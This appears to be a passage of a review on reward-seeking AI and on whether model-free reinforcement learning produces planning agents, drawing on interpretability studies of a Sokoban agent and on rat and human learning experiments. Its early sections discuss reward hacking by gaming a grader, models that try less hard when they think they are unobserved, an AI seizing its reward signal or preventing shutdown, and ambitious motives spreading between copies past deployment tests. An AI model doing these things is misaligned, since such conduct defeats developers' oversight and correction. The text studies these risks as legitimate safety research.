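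It is less clear what a reward-seeker does once there is no reward to get. Redwood Research suggests that some fitness-seekers might always act on the chance that they are still in training, however small it seems. Others might give reward less weight as that chance falls, so their other motives, good or bad, would have more influence. Training favours the first kind if the second sometimes mistakes a training task for real use and tries less hard. That pressure is weak if training tasks never look as real as actual use does.

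Fitness-seekers should also adapt quickly when the reward changes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later essay by Mallen, argues that they mainly need to update their beliefs about what the grader rewards and can then work out how to behave. Developers might redirect them with a few training examples, or with only a description of the new reward if they trust it. The same flexibility would let other people or AI systems manipulate them by offering rewards.

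### When reward-seeking beats local skill

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, turns the competition between reward-seeking and local habits into a small mathematical model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward in one environment is

J = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill, because l comes from habits that may work only in that environment.

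Suppose reward-seeking is rare but effective, with p at 0.01, s at 0.8 and l at 0.5. The expected reward is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.503, only 0.003 more than the local skill would earn alone. Still, the policy-gradient rule favours reward-seeking, because the log-odds of p rise on average by

η × p × (1 − p) × (s − l)

With a learning rate η of 1 and both skills fixed, p reaches 50 per cent after about 360 updates.

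But the local skill also improves, and the model practises it in 99 per cent of attempts. Suppose each update closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance between l and a perfect score of 1, while s stays at 0.8 because the model hardly ever practises it. The local skill then reaches 0.8 after about 90 updates. By then p has risen only from 1 to about 1.1 per cent, and any further gain in local skill lowers p. Reward-seeking fails to spread despite its large initial advantage because the local skill catches up first.

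*Physics of RL* introduces the term "learnability" for how fast a skill improves with practice. High learnability can make up for the lack of an initial advantage. If both skills start at 0.5 and p is 0.01, the model practises the local skill 99 times as often as the reward-seeking skill, so the reward-seeking skill must be more than 99 times as learnable to improve faster at first. That might be possible if one discovery about the grader, such as that it never checks a certain file, raises the reward on many attempts. A commenter added that reasoning about reward might help a model discover effective strategies, but that habits suited to one context could equally make the best strategies easier to find.

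### Why the number of environments matters

Developers train language models on many tasks at once, and learning in one can carry over to others. Suppose an update that makes reward-seeking more likely in one environment has half as much effect in every other, and local skills don't carry over at all. With N similar environments, p then grows faster by a factor of

1 + 0.5 × (N − 1)

In the example above, p has to grow about 9.3 times as fast to pass 50 per cent before the local skill catches up, which takes 18 environments. A rarer starting habit needs more:

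| Starting chance of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 170 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,700 |

*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. Its simulations, which also let the reward-seeking skill improve, give a similar relationship, close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If that held for real models, making reward-seeking rare before reinforcement learning would only delay it, because developers could cancel the effect by adding more environments.

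The conclusion depends heavily on what carries over between environments. If local skills also had a tenth of their effect in every other environment, adding environments would speed up both reward-seeking and the local skill. Reward-seeking's speed relative to the local skill could then rise by at most a factor of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, however many environments the developers added. With s still fixed at 0.8, reward-seeking needs a factor of 9.3, so it would never win.

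The post also includes a version in which the environments differ from one another. They sit at random points in an abstract space, learning carries over more between nearby ones, and their starting skills and learnabilities vary. Adding environments again favours reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills. The pattern was similar for three ways of arranging the points.

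### Objections to the toy model

One commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill. Suppose reasoning about the grader adds 0.05 to the average reward but lengthens answers, and the developers deduct 0.06 for the length. Training would then reduce reward-seeking. The author had explicitly left such penalties out. Limits on network capacity could have the opposite effect, since learning one general skill may take less capacity than learning a separate habit for every environment.

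The same commenter suspected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill. Knowing what a grader checks doesn't enable a model to write the program, so the model might do better to keep improving its programming. The author assumes that the two skills are independent and calls this probably unrealistic, but expects that correcting it would favour reward-seeking. If a model can use everything it has learned about programming while also thinking about the grader, improvements in local skill raise s as well as l, and the habits may never catch up. Whether thinking about the grader then increases reward overall depends on whether it adds more to competent work than it takes away.

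Another difficulty is that other traits besides reward-seeking also carry over to many environments. A commenter gave arithmetic as an example, and someone replied that most useful abstract reasoning skills probably carry over too. So would a general habit of working out what the user wants, and training would favour that habit as much as reward-seeking except where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. The diversity result therefore supports general motives over narrow habits more clearly than it supports reward-seeking over helpfulness.

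Another commenter thought the post ran together two separate questions, whether an AI plans ahead and whether it treats the grader as something it can change. The commenter's example was the fitness agent from Silver and Sutton's proposal. All four combinations are possible, and each can turn out badly:

| | Treats the grader as part of the world it can change | Treats the grader as fixed |
|---|---|---|
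| Plans ahead | Plans to seize control of its reward signal | Plans to force the user to exercise and to prevent a shutdown |
| Does not plan ahead | Alters its reward by chance, and reinforcement makes this a habit | Games the measurements by chance, and reinforcement makes this a habit |

Earlier in the exchange, the author explained that in the post, any reasoning about the grading process counts as reward-seeking, whatever the AI takes "reward" to mean. An AI that reasons about grading might behave well, for instance if it asks itself what a good grader would reward. An increase in p therefore does not necessarily mean more dangerous behaviour, and an AI that plans, without considering the grader, to force the user to exercise would not count towards p.

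*Physics of RL* acknowledges its other simplifications. It puts every attempt into one of two categories, describes the tendency to seek reward with a single number, and assumes that effects from different environments add up. The author thinks existing training runs are too complicated to test these assumptions, and proposes building small language models in which researchers can set or measure the skills, learnabilities and transfer. The tests would also need a reliable measure of reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide.

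### Motives that change after training

Selection during training may not be the main source of an AI's motives. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says he should have stressed that his model leaves out reflection, and that an AI's own deliberation about what it wants might matter most. He notes that culture, as well as natural selection, strongly shapes people's motives. He expects something similar of AI systems once they can remember more, communicate with other copies of themselves and influence their own learning.

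Fitness-seekers may be especially prone to change, because their goals can stop making sense outside training. An AI that wants reward on the current task has no obvious way to apply that goal when nobody is scoring the task, and may look for another goal. Redwood Research describes how one copy might adopt an ambitious aim by chance, or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and then pass the aim to other copies through shared memory or continued training. As an example of a trait spreading this way, it cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. A motive that was rare or absent when training ended could therefore guide many copies later, and tests before deployment would not have found it.

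## Whether model-free training produces agents that plan

Turner analyzes model-free policy-gradient training to argue that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal, whereas the arguments of Gwern, Cohen and Byrnes concern agents that plan. If model-free training can produce such agents, knowing an agent's training algorithm isn't enough to determine which argument applies to it, and researchers have to look for evidence of planning in the trained network.

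An agent can have a model of its world, meaning that someone could predict the results of its actions from information inside the agent, without using that model to choose actions. An agent that does use its model to choose actions is planning, but may be planning for something other than reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) defines a policy as planning towards an internally represented goal if it represents outcomes that it could influence, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to the outcomes it favours. This definition requires the policy to use its model, but doesn't require the favoured outcomes to include reward.

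### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a model-free agent on levels with an eight-by-eight grid and four boxes, then searched its network for plans.

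The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and the network updates this memory three times before every move. No part of the network is designed to predict the next board. Earlier work had still suggested that DRC agents plan, because they outperform MuZero at Sokoban and solve more levels when given extra computing time before they move. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

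Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. To look for the sequences, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Accurate predictions would show that the network's current activity carries information about the agent's future moves.

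Each probe received only the 32 numbers for a single square and had 160 parameters, so it could do little computation of its own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. In these tests, the probes did far better than probes that received the board instead of the network's activity. Adding the activity for neighbouring squares improved the results very little. The network therefore seems to store each part of a plan at the square where that part will happen.

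Over a whole board, the decoded moves form connected routes from boxes to targets, often with a gap or an error. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the first route is short but blocked, and the network replaces it with a longer one that works. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves more closely. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes is mainly examples like these, and it is weaker than the evidence that the network forms them.

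To find out whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained probes. Each figure covers 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 originals:

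| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely across random patterns. The gap between the two kinds of edit is therefore more informative than the success rate alone. This gap is fairly small for box routes in the first layer but large for both kinds of route in the third.

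Planning also appeared at the same stage of training as the benefit from extra time. The researchers saved a copy of the agent every million moves during the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. They measured how well probes could read each copy's plans, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved after standing still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and copies benefited reliably from the extra time only once their plans were well formed.

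Bush and colleagues report similar evidence for DRC agents without the repeated updates and for a DRC agent in a small version of Pac-Man. They also report it for a Sokoban-playing ResNet, a common type of image-processing network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits DRC networks unusually well, because what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours and the network's memory is laid out like the board.

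### How the network extends a route

Probes can show that a network contains a plan, but not how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how a separately trained network of the same design makes its plans. This network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59 store planned moves. For example, a high number at a square in a "push right" channel means the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square.

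The network contains a small pattern of weights, called a kernel, that copies activity in the "push right" channel one square to the right, where the push would move the box. This extends a route forwards from a box. Another kernel copies activity to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, so that routes can turn corners. These have smaller weights, so the network tends to turn a route only when it can't continue straight.

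Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same kernels carry back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets an alternative emerge. Where two routes conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. The network can therefore abandon a route because of where it would lead, and this mechanism supports the earlier study's examples of evaluation. It is cruder than calculating each route's return, and Taufeeque and colleagues call the algorithm "planning-like". They describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, because the kernels encode how each action changes a position.

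To test whether the agent relies on these channels, the researchers removed the information that selected channels had carried over from earlier steps. Removing it from all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Removing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 non-path channels. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action as intended 86.3 per cent of the time.

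The researchers also used what they had learned about the weights to improve the agent. It had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a forty-by-forty level. Four other independently trained networks contained similar channels and kernels.

These two studies show that model-free training can produce a network that holds a partial model and plans with it, but they don't show that it plans towards reward. The routes lead to target squares, and channels that mark the targets help to stop a route from growing past a target. Predicted reward might still play some part, because the network also estimates its return and the researchers could not interpret 21 of its channels. Getting boxes onto targets also earns reward in these levels, so the routes would look the same whether the agent pursued targets or reward.

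### What an agent with many goals must encode

The network might have learned to plan because of something peculiar to Sokoban. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. The agent's choices are enough to work out how the environment responds to each action, to within a calculable error.

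The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for moving between states after each action. The agent can fully observe the state and can reach any state from any other. It chooses each action deterministically, based on its goal and its history. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as opening a door, then fetching a tool, then repairing a machine. It can also include alternatives, such as repairing the machine or alerting an engineer. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

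The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible alternatives. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens only some of the time. Its goal is to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these alternatives, and a competent robot picks the more likely one. If an investigator repeats the test with increasing values of r, and the robot changes its choice at about 70, the door must open about 70 per cent of the time. The investigator needs only the robot's choices, not access to its network.

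Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an even chance, P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Subgoals the agent can chain (n) | Success compared with the best possible | Largest error in the recovered probability |
|---|---|---|
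| 11 | 90% | 0.24 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.07 |
| 901 | 10% | 0.07 |

Long goals can therefore make up for a high failure rate, but an agent can still be far off about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, an agent that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals made of 101 subgoals could be wrong about that probability by nearly 0.005, almost five times its true value.

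The guarantee does not hold when n is 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent is optimal only for the state immediately after its next action, its policy gives no information about the size of these probabilities. Such an agent can therefore be optimal without encoding a model in its policy.

They also tried the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

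Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, since learning a model is unavoidable. They also state that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent that looked up each action in a table listing the right one for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without planning.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a similar example. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, so they look for a model in a network's internal activity instead of inferring one from its performance. A network that handles many long goals could hardly store such a table, so it probably uses a more compact representation,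 but that argument is not part of the theorem.

### Recovering a model from learned values

Some model-free agents store information about how the world works, as well as which action to take. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover a model of the world from the action values that agents learn for several goals.

In the Bellman equation, the value of an action equals the expected reward on arrival plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning adjusts the values until they satisfy this equation for a given world. The new method, P-learning, instead keeps the values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the world until the model satisfies the equation.

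Suppose, for example, that an agent in a maze earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else, and that the discount factor is 0.9. An action then has a value of 0.9ᵈ, where d is the number of steps that remain after it. If the agent values an action at 0.81 for reaching goal A, the action must lead to a square two steps from A. Two squares, X and Y, are that far from A, so the value for A is the same whichever one the action leads to. But if X is one step from goal B and Y is four steps from it, the value for B will be 0.9 if the action leads to X and about 0.66 if it leads to Y.

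The number of goals the method needs depends on how predictable the world is. In a finite world without chance, the values for a single goal are enough to recover the model for almost every reward function, because almost every one gives each state a different value. The maze is an exception because its reward is the same everywhere except at the goal. In a finite world with chance, Letcher and colleagues guarantee recovery when there are at least as many suitable goals as states. Fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. In some worlds with chance, a single reward function would not identify the model, even with the values for every policy and every discount factor.

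In practice the method often needed fewer goals than the theory requires. In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough for a nearly perfect model when movement was certain. Four were enough when wind sometimes moved the agent, and 20 when the agent could teleport.

A harder test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to bring the arm's fingertip to four positions and received reward only for arriving. Its value estimates were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was 0.00012. Presumably the estimates were consistent enough with one another to identify the arm's movements even though many were wrong.

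The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, for three goals the agent had not been trained on. The goals were a fingertip position twice as far away as any in training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular speed of rotation. All three policies performed almost as well as possible in the real simulation. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also tended to yield more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

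The experiment shows that the agent's values contained enough information to solve the new tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent itself could have solved them. P-learning extracted the model, and a separate training process used it. The original agent still chose its actions by looking up values, so it may not have planned.

An agent's goals may also be hard to infer from what it encodes about the world. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, the researchers trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. This suggests that agents with different goals can encode nearly the same model. However, some of the similarity could come from the extraction method, since the models share most of their errors.

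The theory gives no guarantee for so few goals in continuous environments like Reacher, so some of the recovered model's accuracy might come from a bias toward simple dynamics in the network that represents it. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments. The method also requires learned action values, complete observations and knowledge of the reward functions, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model trained by policy gradient.

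### What a single reward requires

The results about many goals don't carry over to an agent with only one goal. Gwern's "win" button is the extreme case, since an agent that presses it needs no model of Othello. He argues that the same is true to a lesser degree in ordinary Othello, because an agent trained to play perfectly doesn't need to represent parts of the board that don't affect the best move.

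The point arose from experiments on networks trained to predict sequences of Othello moves. Li and colleagues report that a fairly simple function could translate such a network's activity into the state of the board. Tracking the whole board helps a network predict every legal next move, but winning requires only the parts that affect the result. Gwern therefore expects reward-based training, if it runs long enough, to erode a network's representation of the whole board, even one that designers built in at the start. Designers could prevent this by also rewarding the network for reconstructing the board.

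Turner doubted that real training reaches an optimal policy. He also pointed out that many different networks can implement the same optimal policy, some using a model and others relying on rules of thumb. The network that training finds depends on how training changes the initial one.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much a policy that is optimal for one reward reveals about its world. In a world with n states and m actions, the answer is exactly

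n × log₂ m bits

With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible policies that assign one action to each state. Suppose an observer initially considers every possible environment equally likely. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and one can show by swapping the labels on the actions that each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ. This holds for every non-constant reward function that depends only on the state.

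For a world with 20 states and five actions, the size that Richens and colleagues tested, this comes to about 46 bits. Describing such a world fully takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals very little about most of them. An agent that chooses actions for many goals reveals more, because each goal adds a new set of choices. Action values can also reveal more than a policy, because they show how good each action is as well as which is best.

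The calculation measures what an observer can learn from the policy, but the network that runs the policy could contain more information. Harwood and colleagues also assume that the policy is optimal, deterministic and without memory. They start by treating all worlds as equally likely, so an orderly world gets no more weight than a chaotic one. In an orderly world, a few facts about doors and walls might predict most of what happens.

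Even agents with an explicit model can succeed without predicting their world well. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents with built-in models that learn partly from reward, on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Reacher. They gave each model a starting observation and a recorded series of actions, had it predict its own later internal states, and compared these with the internal states it formed from the real observations.

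Both agents could earn high reward even though their models' predictions were inaccurate only a few steps ahead. When the agents learned from camera images of the cart and pole, their predictions diverged from the real movement within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The researchers suggest that training for reward allows task-specific shortcuts, or that the agents' policy and value networks compensate for the model's errors.

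Reward is probably only part of the explanation. A third system, LeWM, was trained only to predict, and its predictions were too inaccurate for it to earn high reward when it later used its model to plan. All three systems found it particularly hard to infer velocity from images. The test was also demanding because the recorded actions came from a random policy, chosen to cover many situations, including some that a skilled agent may rarely enter. Still, the results show that an explicit model trained partly on reward need not be accurate beyond what the task requires.

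### Language models bring a model with them

The Sokoban agent learned everything from reward, whereas a language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Ngo and colleagues take pretraining followed by model-free reinforcement learning as the standard set-up for their analysis. Such a system is a mixed case because it learns about the world largely by predicting text, while reward adjusts how it uses that knowledge.

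A great deal of text describes the consequences of events and actions, although predicting text differs from predicting the consequences of one's own actions. For example, knowing what happens when a program contains a certain mistake helps a network predict bug reports and discussions of code. Knowledge learned this way is available as soon as reinforcement learning begins, so the agent doesn't need varied rewards to acquire it.

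Li and colleagues describe an early network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, although nobody had trained the network to do so. They count the neuron as a simple world model, but their definition covers only representations of the world's current state, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. They also warn that a representation may come straight from the data. Counts of which words appear together already contain a rough map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model need not mean that the network computed anything sophisticated.

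Reinforcement learning on a narrow task could in principle erode this knowledge, as in Othello, but Gwern doubts that it would in a large model. If developers used GPT-5 to control a robot, he expects that it would keep most of its knowledge of the world, because it has plenty of capacity and training would end before it forgot much. He expects a smaller model trained to copy its behaviour with less computation to lose far more. Researchers studying how the smaller model understands its situation might then find much less to inspect, even if it acts like the original.

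A language model can also plan in writing, by listing options and working through their consequences before it answers. Bush and colleagues liken the Sokoban agent's revision of its routes to the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, sometimes corrects mistakes in its written reasoning. They add that most research on reasoning in neural networks has relied on behaviour. Written reasoning is easier to read than a network's activity, but showing that it determines the answer requires an experiment like the one in Sokoban, where editing the agent's plan changed what it did.

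The world model that a language model learns from text can include its own training. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4, given no examples, correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training. They expect models to become better at using such knowledge, including knowledge of what their human supervisors look for. A language model may therefore be able to compare actions by how a grader would score them. By contrast, a Sokoban board shows boxes and targets but nothing about the program that calculates the reward.

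A model that can make that comparison doesn't necessarily use it to choose its actions. Ngo and colleagues point out that if a planner judges outcomes by a biased estimate of reward, improving its model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

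## How an internal model changes behaviour

Researchers can search a network for a model of its world, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban player, but psychologists have mostly had to infer such models from behaviour. They change something about an animal's world, then test whether the animal acts differently before it can learn from new rewards.

### Learning a maze without reward

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 1930. Hungry rats ran a maze of 14 junctions once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. The rats that never found food improved only slightly. The third group made far fewer errors as soon as they had found food, and quickly caught up with the group that had always found it.

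If a Q-learner's values started at zero, they would all still be zero after ten days without reward. Once food appeared, its value would spread back one junction per trip, taking 14 trips to reach the first junction. The rats must have learned something about the layout before the food appeared, which Tolman called latent learning. However, leaving the maze may itself have been a small reward. If so, a model-free learner could already have learned the right turns, and the food might only have made the rats more motivated to take them.

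### Spoiling the food

Lowering the value of a reward gives a cleaner test. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The researchers then paired the pellets with injections that made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed it less than the comparison group.

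No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing led to something unpleasant. A Q-learner like the one in the maze would at first have kept pressing. Adams reported a year later that rats with much more practice did keep pressing for the spoiled food. Psychologists call this persistence a habit.

A rat that has learned to associate a food with illness may not act on that association. In other experiments, Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press for a sucrose solution in a single session and made them ill straight afterwards. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat must taste the sucrose again to learn that it is now unpleasant, which they call incentive learning. However, Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without a second taste.

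Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Half the rats received the injection immediately after a sucrose session, and the others received it six hours later, too late to make them dislike the taste. In the test, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action too.

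For actions further from the reward, then, the rats behaved like Byrnes's planner, which judges predicted results by past experience. The action closest to the reward seems to depend partly on a Pavlovian process, in which a cue triggers a response because of what the cue predicts, whether or not the response is useful.

### Wanting a taste that was always disgusting

A Pavlovian response can even reverse before the animal has any good experience to learn from. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three levers that slid out of the walls. One lever signalled a squirt of salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth, another signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and the third signalled nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever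 and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the researchers gave the rats injections that made them crave salt for the first time. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without the squirts. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day. They treated the other two levers as before. Once their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

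A stored value can't explain this, since every earlier squirt had taught the rats that the lever was bad. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) therefore calls the process model-based. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted saltiness, rather than just something unpleasant. But a planner that looked up the value of saltiness in its memory would still have avoided the lever, because it would have found only bad experiences.

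To account for the reversal, Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which the attraction of a cue is roughly

r + log κ + γ V(s′)

Here r is the learned value of what the cue predicts, κ measures how strongly the body's current state boosts that value, and V(s′) is the value of whatever follows. Suppose r is −3 and nothing follows. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue's value stays at −3. If salt hunger raises κ to 100, the cue's value rises to about +1.6. The boost must apply only to cues for salt, because otherwise the other levers would have become more attractive too.

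The reward also changes with the body's state. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty taste normally pushes the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline, but after salt depletion it produces larger peaks than sugar does. Many researchers treat dopamine activity as the brain's counterpart of a reward signal in machine learning. If that is right, the lever experiment suggests that rats can anticipate how rewarding a taste would be now, even though it has never been rewarding before.

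Byrnes's planner could not do this. But the need for salt is ancient, and evolution may have built in a special link between the need and the taste, so the experiment doesn't show that a brain can work out the reward for anything it imagines. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with studies in which salt-deprived rats failed to work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. In other studies, however, salt-deprived rats immediately pressed more on a lever that had been paired with salt.

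The new desire wasn't practical either, since the metal lever was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Dayan and Berridge expect the rats would probably have approached the sugar lever even if doing so had reduced their supply of sugar. An agent can therefore use a model to work out what it wants without using one to work out how to get it.

### Planning in a two-step game

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game to separate the two kinds of learning in people. A player chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a yellow screen 70 per cent of the time and a green one 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. The player then chooses between two further symbols on that screen, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

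The trials where a symbol leads to its less usual screen distinguish a model-free learner from a planner. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on green and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the win. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because green now looks better and B usually leads there.

To put numbers on this, let every choice and screen start with a value of 0.5, treat each screen as having a single value, and use a learning rate of 0.5. After one choice of A, the values are:

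| A led to | Result | Model-free values of A and B | Model-free choice | Planner's values of A and B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (usual) | Win | 0.75 and 0.50 | A | 0.675 and 0.575 | A |
| Yellow (usual) | No win | 0.25 and 0.50 | B | 0.325 and 0.425 | B |
| Green (unusual) | Win | 0.75 and 0.50 | A | 0.575 and 0.675 | B |
| Green (unusual) | No win | 0.25 and 0.50 | B | 0.425 and 0.325 | A |

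Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as a model-free learner would be. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the symbol had led to its usual screen, which is a sign of planning because a model-free learner ignores that information. The win effect was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the planning effect was positive in 10.

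The researchers also fitted a formula that mixes the values from the two methods. The median weight was 61 per cent for the model-free values and 39 per cent for the planner's. With those weights, a player who wins after an unusual transition values A at about 0.68 and B at about 0.57, a weaker preference for A than after a usual transition, when the values are about 0.72 and 0.53.

Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, partly reflected predictions from planning. This was less expected, because the activity had seemed to reflect only model-free prediction errors, the gaps between expected and received reward. The signal reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices relied more on it, which counts against a separate model-free learner in that part of the brain.

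### How a brain might choose between the methods

In 2005, Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan had suggested that the brain uses both methods so that it can rely on whichever is less uncertain. As Dayan and Berridge explain, a planner learns a great deal from a few experiences, but its long calculations add noise. A model-free learner needs more experience because it updates its estimates from other estimates that are inaccurate at first. With enough practice, its values become reliable and need no further calculation.

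Suppose that after n trials the model-free estimate has a variance of 100/n and the planner's has a variance of 20/n + 1, where the 1 is noise from planning. After 10 trials the variances are 10 and 3, so the planner controls behaviour. The variances are equal after 80 trials, and after that the model-free values control behaviour. This would explain why rats with a lot of practice kept pressing for spoiled food. If the payoffs keep changing, the model-free estimates never become that reliable, which is one reason Daw and colleagues let the payoffs in their game drift.

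### Doubts about the model-free half

The theory predicts that long practice turns people's actions into habits, but researchers have found this hard to produce in the laboratory. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which extra training did not make people less sensitive to a reward's loss of value. Habits may take longer to form than an experiment lasts, or people may return to planning whenever an experimenter changes the rules.

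The mixture in the two-step game may also be a poor measure of how well people can plan. The original version gave players little incentive to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out, and researchers have since designed a version where planning earns more reward. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that people given fuller instructions behaved almost entirely like planners. They also showed that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the game can look partly model-free. For example, a player who lands on green after choosing A might think that A now usually leads to green. If the player wins there, choosing A again is sensible under that belief.

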